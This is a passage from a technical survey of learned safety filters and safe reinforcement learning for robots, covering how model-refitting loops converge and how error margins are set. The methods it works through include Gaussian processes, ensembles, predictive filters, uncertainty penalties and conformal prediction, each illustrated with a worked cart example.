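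The tests used a four-legged robot and a two-legged running robot in simulation. The robots had to run while keeping away from walls or a moving object, or while staying within a corridor. The table gives the total cost, in thousands, that each method incurred before it found a policy that met the constraint and reached a given reward:

| Task | Model-based method | Three methods without a model |
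|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, walls | 18 | 385 to 527 |
| Running robot, moving object | 58 | 100 to 515 |
| Four-legged robot, corridor | 107 | 1,548 to 2,395 |

These totals are lower mainly because training was shorter. The model-based method needed 10 to 20 times fewer real samples but kept to the constraint slightly less consistently during training, which Zanger and colleagues attribute to poor early estimates of the policy's value. For the running robot, the method's total was only 42 percent lower than the best alternative's, so its cost per step may well have been higher.

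Stopping predicted trajectories based on their uncertainty mattered more than adjusting the share of real data. With a fixed schedule of trajectory lengths, the value estimates often deteriorated, sometimes permanently. The method also did poorly in preliminary tests on a standard set of safety tasks where the robot could observe only part of the state.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a separate safety filter to this kind of loop. It trains the filter only on the model's predictions until the filter passes an evaluation. The filtered policy then collects new data on the real system. Retraining the model on the larger data set allows a less restrictive filter in the next round.

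### When repeated refitting settles

A loop of this kind may approach a stable model, which refitting leaves unchanged, or it may keep switching between different models. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a condition for the first outcome. They consider any model whose use changes the data, such as a bank's forecast that a borrower will default, which raises the interest rate and with it the risk of default. In each round, the model's owner refits it to the data that the previous model produced. Three quantities matter:

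- The sensitivity ε is the most that the distribution of the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature the loss has, and therefore measures how firmly the data determine the best parameters.

If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated refitting converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If the ratio is 1 or more, refitting never converges in some cases.

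Suppose the cart's model has one unknown, a drift of d centimetres per step, and the engineer refits d by least squares. When the model predicts more drift, the filter makes the cart move more gently, and this reduces the true drift to 1 − εd. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is simply ε < 1:

| ε | Successive estimates of the drift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, … | settles at 0.67 |
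| 1.0 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | alternates for ever |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, … | swings grow |

With ε = 1, in every other round the filter makes no allowance for drift, and the cart violates the constraint by 1 cm. In the rounds between, the filter is too cautious, allowing for 1 cm of drift that does not occur. Keeping the data from all rounds, as in the loop at the start of this section, can dampen these swings. In this example, the first refit to all the data gives an estimate of 1, and every later refit gives 0.5.

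More data cannot help if no stable model exists. Suppose the cart's true gain is 1.0 for pushes below 0.9 and 1.25 for harder ones, but the model has a single gain. After a hard push, refitting on the latest round raises the model's gain to 1.25, and the filter reduces the push to 0.8. The cart then stops at 9.8, and the next refit lowers the gain to 1.0. The filter allows a push of 1 again, which takes the cart to 10.25. If the engineer keeps all the data, the push eventually fluctuates around 0.9, but about four rounds in nine still break the limit, by roughly 0.12. A model with separate gains for gentle and hard pushes would solve the problem. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), sudden changes in the data are common when a decision depends on whether a prediction passes a threshold. A filter that accepts or rejects whole plans works this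 way, so a tiny change in its model can send the system along an entirely different route.

Applying the theorem to real filters is difficult. With finite data, Perdomo and colleagues need a condition twice as strict, and the model gets only close to the stable one. Neural networks generally lack the strongly convex loss that the theorem requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without it, but under a different assumption about how the data depend on the model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still presents the original condition as the basic result and notes that the guarantee is lost if any of its three assumptions fails.

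A stable model is also not necessarily a good one. It has the lowest error possible on the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the highest error of any model when each is measured on the data it produces. Repeated refitting converges to that model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. For a filter, stability means only that the model and the data have stopped changing, so an engineer still has to check how often the system breaks its limits.

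### Collecting the first data safely

The main objection to refitting is that the data come too late. If the first model is badly wrong about what the first policy does, the system gathers the corrective data by breaking its limits. The cart can avoid this with a test push of 1 at x = 5, well short of the limit, which reveals the same gain as a push at x = 9 if the gain is the same everywhere. For a machine that behaves differently near its limits, tests elsewhere are less informative.

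*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general solution called SOOPER. It requires a safe prior policy, which performs the task poorly but stays within the limits. This policy might come from a simulator or old data. A new policy explores, and the system switches to the prior before exploration becomes too risky.

The safety constraint is a budget for the expected total cost of an episode. Before each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the system takes the proposed action and then follows the prior. The estimate includes a penalty for the model's epistemic uncertainty along the way. If the sum is below the budget, the system takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the prior for the rest of the episode.

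Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4, and the model predicts that an action will lead to a further cost of 3. With an uncertainty penalty of 4, the total is 11, which exceeds the budget, so the prior takes over. If data from later episodes reduce the penalty to 2, the total is 9 and the system can take the action. Refitting therefore gradually expands what the system may do.

The exploring policy trains on the model's predictions, so its mistakes in training do no harm. A predicted episode ends whenever the real system would switch to the prior, and the policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned. The policy therefore gains from triggering the switch only when the prior would do better. A bonus for uncertain states and actions encourages the policy to collect data that improve the model.

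Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, every episode during learning meets the constraint. They also prove that the average shortfall in reward, compared with the best safe policy, tends to zero. The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian, and the dynamics are smooth in a precise sense, with known bounds.
- The true dynamics always lie within the model's stated uncertainty.
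- The prior meets the constraint for every model that is plausible at the start, including the true one.
- From any state, the prior's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

The last condition is needed because exploration can take the system to states that the prior alone would never have reached, and from which it may be unable to recover.

The constraint also limits only the average cost across runs, so an individual run can exceed the budget. One serious collision counts the same as several minor ones with the same total cost. Wendl and colleagues name limits on particular states as an open problem, along with learning in a single continuous run without resets.

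In five simulated tasks, SOOPER started with priors trained on altered dynamics and then continued learning on the true ones. It met the constraint throughout training in all five, and its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that did so. It also met the constraint when the controller had only camera images, and when the prior came from two million recorded transitions instead of a simulator.

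The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car earned about twice the prior's reward while meeting the constraint throughout. In all these experiments, the uncertainty estimate came from disagreement among neural networks, and such an estimate may not satisfy the theorem's second assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee these results, though they are good evidence that the method works on such tasks.

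### What a refitted model can still miss

As a policy improves, its behavior often becomes more regular, so its data vary less. The model can fit such data very well and still predict the wrong effect for an action, as in the quadrotor study, where stronger random changes to the actions corrected the gains. For a related reason, Ross and Bagnell reserve half of each round's data for exploration. If exploration data become a small share of the total, refitting can make the model less accurate on them while only slightly reducing its error on the current policy's data.

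Fitting a model to minimise average error also gives little weight to rare states near the limit. Suppose 50 of 10,000 recorded steps are near the limit, with an average error of 0.2, and the average error on the other steps is 0.01. The average over all steps is about 0.011. Eliminating the error near the limit would lower it by about 0.001, roughly the same as cutting the error on the other steps by 10 percent. A successful filter makes this imbalance worse because it keeps the system away from the limit, so fewer steps are recorded there.

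*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage by concentrating training data around trajectories that only just avoid a violation. It calculates these trajectories using optimal control theory. In simulation and on a car that shared control with a human driver, this made a learned safety filter train faster and fail less often. But the calculation requires a model of the dynamics, so an error in that model can put the samples in the wrong place.

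Each refit also makes the previous margin out of date. The engineer calculated that margin from the old model's residuals under the old policy, and both have now changed. Even if the new model has a lower average error, its errors can be larger in some of the states the new policy visits. The engineer can't set the new margin from the refit data, because a model's errors on its own training data are usually smaller than its errors on new data. Each round therefore needs extra on-policy episodes held out of the fit. Recalculating the margin from these episodes creates a second loop, and the margin may not converge even when the model does.

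## Margins based on the model's own uncertainty

Some models output an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. A filter can use this estimate as a margin, which then varies with the state and action and changes when the model is refitted. The margin protects the system only if the estimated uncertainty is at least as large as the real error, so each method needs an assumption under which this holds.

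### From a fixed bound to one that varies

The simplest margin uses the same error bound for every action. For the cart, with pushes of up to 2, that bound is 0.4, and at x = 9 it limits the push to 0.6. A bound that depends on the action wastes less of the available room. The cart's residual never exceeds 0.2|u|, so at x = 9 the filter can require

u + 0.2|u| ≤ 1

This allows a push of 0.833, which takes the cart exactly to 10. The same formula gives a margin of 0.02 for a push of 0.1 and 0.4 for a push of 2. The formula also avoids the circular dependence described earlier, because the filter computes a new margin for every action it checks.

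A varying bound also fixes the example from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, in which a fixed margin drove a safe system across its limit. The model's error there is (2 + x)|u|. Using this error as the margin makes the barrier condition u + 0.5x ≥ (2 + x)|u|. At x = 1, the filter then allows inputs between −0.125 and 0.25. It changes the proposed input from −0.3 to −0.125, and the true state moves away from the limit, though more slowly than before.

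In both examples, the engineer has a formula for the error. Usually there is no formula, and the model has to estimate the error from data.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a model that describes a whole range of plausible functions. It needs four inputs:

- recorded transitions
- the size of the measurement noise, σ_w
- a prior mean m₀, which is the best guess before any data, such as an engineer's model
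- a kernel k(z, z′), which specifies how closely related the function's values are at two state-action pairs z and z′

For each state variable, the output at a new pair z is a mean and a standard deviation:

m(z) = m₀(z) + k(z)ᵀ(K + σ_w²I)⁻¹(y − m₀)

σ²(z) = k(z,z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + σ_w²I)⁻¹k(z)

K contains the kernel values between all recorded pairs, k(z) contains those between z and each recorded pair, and y contains the measured results. The filter treats every next state within m(z) ± βσ(z) as possible, so a larger β makes the filter more cautious.

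For the cart, suppose the Gaussian process models the residual as a function of the push. Before any data, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.5, and the kernel has a length scale of 1, which means that pushes differing by much less than 1 have similar residuals. An engineer records a single push of 0.3, with a residual of 0.06 and no noise. With β = 2, the filter at x = 9 allows the following pushes, starting again from x = 9 after each refit:

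| Recorded pushes | Largest push allowed | Where the cart stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.626 | 9.75 |
| 0.3 and 0.626 | 0.79 | 9.95 |

The allowed push approaches 0.833 from the safe side, but the fixed margin of 0.06, which came from small pushes, allowed a push of 0.94 and let the cart reach 10.13.

The result depends on the length scale. If the engineer sets it to 10, the Gaussian process predicts that the residual will change very little between a push of 0.3 and one of 0.9. After the first observation, the filter allows a push of 0.88, and the cart stops at 10.06. The single observation fits both length scales perfectly, so the engineer gets no warning. The formula for σ also contains no measured results, so as long as the kernel stays fixed, surprising measurements shift the mean but do not widen the interval.

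Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a known result on how large β must be for the interval to contain the truth at every state and action, in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ:

β = B + √(2(G + 1 + ln(d/δ)))

G is the largest reduction in uncertainty that the data collected so far could have produced, and d is the number of state variables. B bounds the difference between the true dynamics and the prior mean, measured in a norm that is large for functions that vary more rapidly than the kernel suggests. With B = 1, G = 5, d = 4 and δ = 0.05, β is about 5.6, so the guaranteed interval is almost three times as wide as the one used for the cart.

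The result requires independent Gaussian noise and a known value of B. Data can show that a chosen B is too small, but no finite data set can show that it is large enough, because the function could change abruptly between two observations.

### Ensembles

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so for larger problems engineers usually measure uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of neural networks fitted to the same data from different random starting weights. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* justifies this on the grounds that the networks should converge to the same prediction where there are data and disagree elsewhere.

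The disagreement between the networks is a useful margin only if it grows at least as fast as their error. For example, the cart's gain is 1.0 for pushes below 0.9 and 1.25 for harder ones. If the data contain only gentle pushes, five networks may all learn a gain of 1.0 and apply it to harder pushes too. At x = 9, they would all predict that a push of 1 takes the cart to 10, but it would reach 10.25. More data on gentle pushes would bring their predictions even closer together. Networks with the same structure and training data tend to extrapolate in similar ways, so their agreement far from the data is weak evidence that they are right.

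### Tightening the constraints along a plan

A multi-step plan needs a margin at each step. The Lipschitz bound given earlier can grow exponentially along the plan because it assumes that nothing corrects the errors. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 predictive safety filter accounts for the controller's ability to steer back towards the plan.

At every time step, the filter looks for a backup plan of N steps. The plan starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one and ends in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If each limit is scaled to equal 1, the plan must stay below 1 − t_i at step i, where

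t_0 = 0 and t_(i+1) = t_i + ε·q^(i/2)

The number ε is the tightening for one step of error. The number q, between 0 and 1, is smaller when feedback can bring the system back to the plan faster. Each step adds less tightening than the one before, so t_i never exceeds ε/(1 − √q).

In the pendulum test, Wabersich and Zeilinger used q = 0.99, ε = 0.02 and N = 20. These values lower the upper limit from 185 degrees to 181 degrees one step ahead and 149 degrees ten steps ahead, and shrink the terminal set from 30 to 19 degrees either side of the bottom. At 58 steps ahead, no state would satisfy the tightened limits. With faster feedback, such as q = 0.81, the tightening would never exceed 20 percent.

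The gradual tightening also ensures a backup plan remains available. If the filter cannot find a new plan of N steps, it looks for one of N − 1 steps, and the rest of the previous plan is nearly a solution. The state that was step i + 1 of the old plan is now step i, so its limit is looser by t_(i+1) − t_i. That difference leaves room for the last prediction error and for the feedback that corrects it. The filter can keep shortening the plan until the system reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over.

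The argument works only if each error is small enough for the tightening to cover, so the filter also limits the model's uncertainty along the plan. For the pendulum, it limited the sum of the predicted standard deviations of angle and speed to 0.02, and to less at later steps. New data reduce these standard deviations, which lets plans enter new regions.

The theorem states that, for every ε, the filter can tolerate errors up to some size ê. If the errors stay below ê with a chosen probability and a first plan exists, the system meets all its constraints forever with at least that probability. The theorem does not give a practical value for ê, so Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest simulating the filter on many models drawn from the learned distribution and lowering ê until no simulation breaks a constraint. This replaces part of the proof with a test. In their simulation, the pendulum swung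 up after eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, without violating a constraint. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

### Adding uncertainty to the predicted cost

When the constraint is a budget for expected total cost, a method can build in a margin by adding an extra cost for uncertain actions. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive how large this extra cost must be. Let D(x,u) be the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state, and let b limit how strongly future cost depends on the state. A policy's true total cost then exceeds the predicted one by at most the discounted sum of γ·b·D(x,u) over the states and actions it visits in the model. A planner can simulate those visits without running the policy. It does not have D, but if p(x,u) is at least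 as large as D(x,u) everywhere, it can use the inflated cost

c(x,u) + γ·b·p(x,u)

Any policy that keeps the inflated cost within the budget in the model also keeps the true cost within it.

For a system with S states and A actions, both finite, Ma and colleagues prove that the following penalty is sufficient with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of times the data contain the state-action pair:

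p = √( S/(8n) · ln(4SA/δ) )

Replacing 4SA with 4KSA extends the guarantee to all K episodes of training, so with the same probability no episode uses an unsafe policy.

This penalty is very large. On an 8 × 8 grid with four actions and δ = 0.05, lowering p to 0.1 takes about 7,900 visits to each state-action pair, or two million samples across all pairs. The paper's experiment on a grid of this size collected 15,000 samples, about 59 per pair if spread evenly. That gives p = 1.16, although the distance it bounds cannot exceed 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty can leave no feasible policy.

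In practice they replace it with κ times a simpler measure of uncertainty, such as 1/√n, and adjust κ after each episode:

κ ← max(0, κ + α·(observed cost − budget))

With α = 0.1, an episode with a cost of 14 against a budget of 10 raises κ by 0.4. An episode with a cost below the budget lowers κ. This rule needs no bound on the model's error, but the safety proof no longer applies, because κ rises only after a cost has exceeded the budget.

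On 100 randomly generated grids, the adaptive version never violated the constraint during training, while every fixed value of κ that the team tried led to violations. They also tested a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, with an average speed limit of 152. The other three methods in the table do not use a model:

| Method | Training episodes | Final return | Final cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
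|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive penalty | 100 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 |
| PPO, no constraint | 1,000 | 2,791 | 297 | 378 |

The adaptive penalty did less well on a racing game controlled from images, in which the car must never skid. The car skidded in 93 of 200 training episodes with the adaptive penalty, compared with 172 with FOCOPS and 101 with PPO-Lagrangian, which never learned to drive. A fixed κ of 10 often prevented the policy from learning either task.

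The uncertainty measure for HalfCheetah was the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in the ensemble. Each network's standard deviation is its estimate of the noise, so the measure can stay low where all the networks are wrong. The racing task used disagreement between networks instead.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, penalise unsafe states rather than uncertain actions. Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, treats an unsafe state as permanent, with a reward of −C at every later step. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and a doomed system reaches an unsafe state within H steps, it is sufficient that

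C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

A set of possible next states represents the model's uncertainty. If the set always contains the true next state and the planner assumes the worst one, the planner chooses a safe action wherever some action has a high enough worst-case value. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues averaged over the networks instead, because assuming the worst case was too conservative and hindered exploration. This version had far fewer violations than several methods without a model, but the theorem about worst-case planning does not cover it.

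### From a simulator to a real machine

The same kind of penalty can help a policy trained entirely in a simulator to stay safe on a real robot. Engineers often prepare for the difference by domain randomisation, which means training the policy on many copies of the simulator with different values for quantities such as mass and friction. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, point out that this averages the cost over all copies, so the real cost can be higher. They show that it is at most

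average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) · (average distance between simulated and real next states)

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the expected future cost. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the distance is 99L, so small errors matter a great deal.

Because the distance to reality is unknown, SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators in its place. At each training step, n simulators with different parameters predict the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm adds up the variances of their predictions over all state variables, multiplies the sum by a constant λ, and adds the result to the cost. Any standard method for learning under a cost budget can then train the policy.

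As and colleagues prove that the policy is safe in the real system if the penalty is at least as large as the worst error the bound allows. The variance meets this condition for a suitable λ when the real system is close enough to the simulated ones, but nobody can check how close it is without real data. An effect that all the simulators omit, such as motor delay, does not increase the variance between them.

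SPiDR nevertheless met the constraint on both a small race car and a four-legged robot, without any training on real data. Ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but clearly violated it on both machines. Each policy ran five trials on the car and ten on the robot. The car also earned more reward with SPiDR, because the more cautious policy overshot its target less often. In a separate racing simulation, where the test environment included effects missing from the training simulator, SPiDR was the only one of four methods to meet the constraint. The penalty can therefore give some protection against omitted effects, probably because they tend to matter most in fast manoeuvres, where the simulators' predictions also differ.

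In the three simulated tasks where the team varied the number of simulators, eight were enough to meet the constraint, and using up to 32 added little training time.

### Requiring safety in every sampled model

A penalty at each step can be more cautious than necessary. It may combine errors that no single model would make, for instance by treating a robot as too heavy at one step and too light at the next. Vignola and colleagues instead draw complete functions from a Gaussian process and require a policy to be safe in each of them. Their algorithm works as follows:

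1. Draw M possible versions of the dynamics from the Gaussian process before any learning.
2. Refit the Gaussian process to all the data, and clip each version so that it stays within the interval m ± βσ.
3. Find the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is at most C − Δ in every version, where C is the budget and Δ is a margin. The policy must also visit states and actions with a minimum total uncertainty.
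4. Run the policy, add its data, and return to step 2.
5. When no safe policy is uncertain enough, stop exploring and return the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

The minimum uncertainty in step 3 ensures that each episode provides new information. It has no effect when the best policy is already informative enough, whereas an exploration bonus always influences the choice of policy.

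The safety proof requires at least one version to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ)))

where φ grows as ζ gets smaller. The margin Δ covers the remaining difference. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost then stays within the budget in every episode, provided that at least one policy is safe, with room to spare, for all dynamics considered plausible at the start. The algorithm also stops after a finite number of episodes. Its final policy is nearly as good as the best one it could reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

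The required numbers can be enormous. With B = 1, φ = 2 and δ = 0.05, a system with two state variables needs about 440 versions, and one with four needs about 66,000. The margin is

Δ = ζ·√d·T²·c_max/σ_w

for episodes of T steps that cost at most c_max each. With ζ = 0.001, d = 4, T = 50, c_max = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, Δ is 50, as much as a whole episode can cost. A smaller ζ reduces Δ but increases M.

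Vignola and colleagues used M = 30 and a smaller margin to swing up a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart. The policies met the constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. Both tasks had violations when the team ignored the uncertainty and applied the constraint only to the mean prediction. The main experiments drew a new random prediction at every step, which is faster but loses the consistency that the proof relies on. A separate comparison that drew complete functions, as in the proof, gave similar rewards and no violations.

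For larger problems, an ensemble of five networks replaces the sampled functions. Vignola and colleagues describe this version as a heuristic that the theorems do not cover. They tested it on the race-car task that Wendl and colleagues used, with 60 control decisions per second. They first fitted the networks to 25,000 real transitions from a safe but suboptimal policy, then let the car learn over 75 episodes in each of three runs. The average cost, which measured the energy lost in collisions, stayed within the budget throughout, and the reward rose above that of the initial policy. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs during training. The budget allowed light contact with the tyres. Like SOOPER's, it limited only the expected cost, so an occasional hard collision remains possible.

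### A filter that treats uncertainty as failure

Dyna-SAuR, the algorithm in the *Dyna-Style* paper, treats an unreliable prediction as a failure, as the latent filter of Seo and colleagues does. It measures the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among its seven networks, and counts a state-action pair as certain if this value is below a threshold. During training on predicted runs, the filter earns 1 point for every step that is both safe and certain. If a step is unsafe or uncertain, the run ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) points, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

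The filter's total discounted score V has a direct interpretation, since the expected number of steps before failure is at least

log_γ( (1 − V(1 − γ))/2 )

For V = 50, this is about 138 steps. The bound applies to runs in the model, and to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate in the certain region.

The filter chooses a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions, rather than choosing a safe action directly, and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. It describes the boundary by an arrow of length between 0 and 1 that points towards the allowed actions. A longer arrow forbids more actions. For a single motor with actions from −1 to 1, an arrow of length 0.75 pointing right allows only actions of at least 0.5. Some action is always allowed, so the filter never needs slack, but the allowed action may still be unsafe. When the researchers instead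 had the filter learn the boundary's coefficients directly, it did not become reliable.

Dyna-SAuR was tested on a cart that had to balance a pole while moving close to the end of its track, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. It had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three comparison methods, and at most one per training run on the cart task. Among the safe methods, it earned the highest reward on the cart task and matched the best on the walker. A model-based method without any safety mechanism earned more on both tasks.

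These failure counts exclude the initial data collection. Before learning began, the team collected 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, without safety constraints. The comparison is fair because the other methods had the same number of steps before counting started, but an engineer with a real walking robot would still need a safe way to collect the data. The walker needed so many steps because the filter has to evaluate whole regions of a six-dimensional action space. To cover that space, the researchers added noise to the initial controller's actions and replaced every second action with a random one, which is much stronger excitation than the Koopman study used.

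They also checked the models' accuracy in the certain region by comparing predictions with the simulator on two slices of the cart's state space. For the models from the first five rounds of one training run, every tested pair in the certain region had an error below 0.01. The accurate region was considerably larger than the certain region, so the filter was more cautious than necessary. This is direct evidence that disagreement can identify reliable predictions, but only for a system with four state variables and one action. They reported no such check for the walker, where contact with the ground makes prediction harder.

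### Margins that leave no safe choice

Uncertainty can also make the filter forbid actions that are obviously safe. Suppose the cart is at x = 9.8, and the Gaussian process from the earlier example has only the observation at u = 0.3. Standing still is safe, but the upper end of the interval for u = 0 is 0.35, more than the 0.2 left before the limit. The filter would allow a backward push of about 0.6, but if the motor can push backwards with at most 0.5, no action is allowed and the filter has to use slack.

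This happens because neither this kernel nor the prior mean rules out a cart moving without a push. An engineer can add that knowledge by modelling the residual as proportional to u. The interval at u = 0 then shrinks to a point, and the filter always allows the cart to stand still. The same assumption would be harmful for the cart whose gain rises at 0.9, because the model would give narrow intervals for hard pushes based only on data from gentle ones.

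Even when some action remains available, caution can reduce reward. As and colleagues note that their penalty can keep a policy away from states that are safe and rewarding but uncertain in simulation. In Dyna-SAuR, the walker's reward stopped improving early, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of enlarging the certain region when there are many state variables. An engineer who wants to reduce β or λ for this reason needs evidence that the intervals are wider than necessary. The most direct evidence is how often the true next state falls inside the intervals on runs of the policy that will use them.

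## Margins calibrated on observed errors and carried across policy updates

A model's own uncertainty estimate can be too small, such as when every network in an ensemble makes the same mistake. Conformal prediction instead sets the margin from measured errors, so it works with any model, and a poor model gets a large margin. But its guarantee covers only cases like those measured, and a new policy produces different ones.

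### Split conformal prediction

The usual version is called split conformal prediction because it divides the data into one part for fitting and one for calibration:

1. Fit the model to the first part and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. For each of the n cases in the second part, calculate a score, such as the length of the residual.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and add infinity at the end.
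4. Use the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the bound. Here α is the acceptable share of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the bound is the 90th smallest score. If the next case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts it at or below the bound. This holds for any model and any shape of error distribution.

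With eight cases, k is 9, and the ninth score is infinity. A finite bound requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, which means at least nine cases for α = 0.1.

The 90 percent is an average over possible calibration sets, and any one set may happen to contain unusually small errors. An engineer can allow for this by replacing α in the quantile with the smaller value

α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

and taking position ⌈n(1 − α)⌉ with that value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set then gives a bound that covers at least the intended share of new cases. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the adjusted value is 0.061 with 1,000 cases but only 0.013 with 200, so the bound becomes the 198th smallest of 200 scores. With fewer than 150 cases, the formula gives no bound at all.

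### From one step to a whole run

A margin that covers 95 percent of steps will miss about five times in 100 steps. To cover all 100 steps with 95 percent probability, an engineer can divide the permitted 5 percent equally among them, which allows each step a 0.05 percent chance of a miss. This works because the chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the chances at each step. A finite margin then requires at least 1/0.0005 − 1 = 1,999 calibration residuals. With exactly that number, the margin equals the largest residual, so a single outlier determines it. If the filter has four constraints that share the 5 percent, the requirement rises to 7,999.

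Kushwaha and Biron had too few calibration residuals for this on all of their quadrotor and cart-pole tasks, so the margins would have had to be infinite.

The alternative is to give each run a single score, its largest error at any step. A bound on this score covers the whole run, and 19 calibration runs are enough for a finite margin at 95 percent. Those runs still contain 1,900 steps, but only whole runs have to be exchangeable, which is more realistic because errors at neighbouring steps tend to be similar. With 199 runs, the margin is the 190th smallest score, so extreme errors in up to nine runs do not affect it.

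### Carrying the margin to the next policy

Scoring whole runs does not remove the circular dependence between the margin and the policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with it by bounding how much the error can grow when the policy changes. They introduced the method in November 2025, in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, for a vehicle that moves among other agents. In June 2026 they extended it to barrier-function filters that use an inexact model. Each episode consists of many runs:

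1. Run the current policy, which uses the margin r.
2. Calculate the conformal bound q from the errors in these runs. This bound is valid for the current policy.
3. Choose a new margin that exceeds q by at least as much as the change of policy could add to the error.
4. Compute the new policy with that margin and return to step 1.

Step 3 is still circular, since the change of policy depends on the new margin. Two sensitivities resolve this. Let L_U be the most that any action can change when the margin changes by one unit, and let β be the most that a run's largest error can change when the actions change by one unit. With κ = β·L_U, the error can grow by at most κ times the change in the margin. It is therefore sufficient that

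r_next ≥ q + κ·|r_next − r|

The smallest solution depends on whether the margin shrinks or grows.

- If q ≤ r, the margin can shrink, so |r_next − r| is r − r_next. Collecting the terms gives (1 + κ)·r_next ≥ q + κr, and the smallest solution is r_next = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).
- If q > r, the margin has to grow, so |r_next − r| is r_next − r. This gives (1 − κ)·r_next ≥ q − κr, and for κ < 1 the smallest solution is r_next = (q − κr)/(1 − κ).

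For a current margin of r = 1.0, the formulas give these new margins:

| κ | New margin if q = 0.6 | New margin if q = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.733 | 1.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.778 | 2.00 |

In the second row, the margin falls by 0.333 when q is 0.6, so the error could grow by 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067. The new margin exceeds q by exactly this amount.

If κ is 1 or more, enlarging a margin that is too small cannot fix it, because each extra unit of margin may add a unit or more of error. In the earlier example where a margin drove a safe system across its limit, κ is at least 2. The rule gives no valid larger margin when that system starts without one, so an engineer who knew κ would not have deployed that filter.

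For the cart at x = 9, a margin m allows a push of 1 − m, which has a residual of 0.2(1 − m), so κ is 0.2. If the first margin is 0.7, the filter allows a push of 0.3, and q is 0.06. The rule then gives a new margin of (0.06 + 0.14)/1.2 = 1/6, and the cart stops at exactly 10. Setting the margin to q, without an allowance for the change of policy, lets the cart reach 10.13. In the next two rounds of this simpler rule, the cart reaches 9.97 and 10.005.

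The cart example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that the engineer does not know the error in the model's gain, here 0.2. If the engineer estimated κ = 0.1 instead, the new margin would be 0.118, and the cart would reach 10.06.

If the bound on κ is correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, each run of the new policy stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − α. A run that stays within the margin is safe if the planner or filter can satisfy its constraint throughout. The guarantee applies to one update at a time. With δ = 0.05, the permitted failure probabilities add up to 100 percent after 20 updates, so a long series needs a much smaller δ. The planning version also needs an initial margin that is already safe, which in practice is usually very large.

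### When the margin settles

With repeated updates, the margin should approach a value r* that equals the error quantile of the policy it produces. For the cart, r* is 1/6. Let e be the distance between the current margin and r*, and suppose each measured quantile is within C of its true value. After one update, the distance is at most

e_next ≤ 2κ/(1 − κ) · e + C/(1 − κ)

The first factor is below 1 only if κ < 1/3. With κ = 0.2, an update at least halves the distance, apart from the measurement error, and the margin ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) = 2.5C of r*. With κ = 0.3, the factor is 0.86 and the final distance can be 10C.

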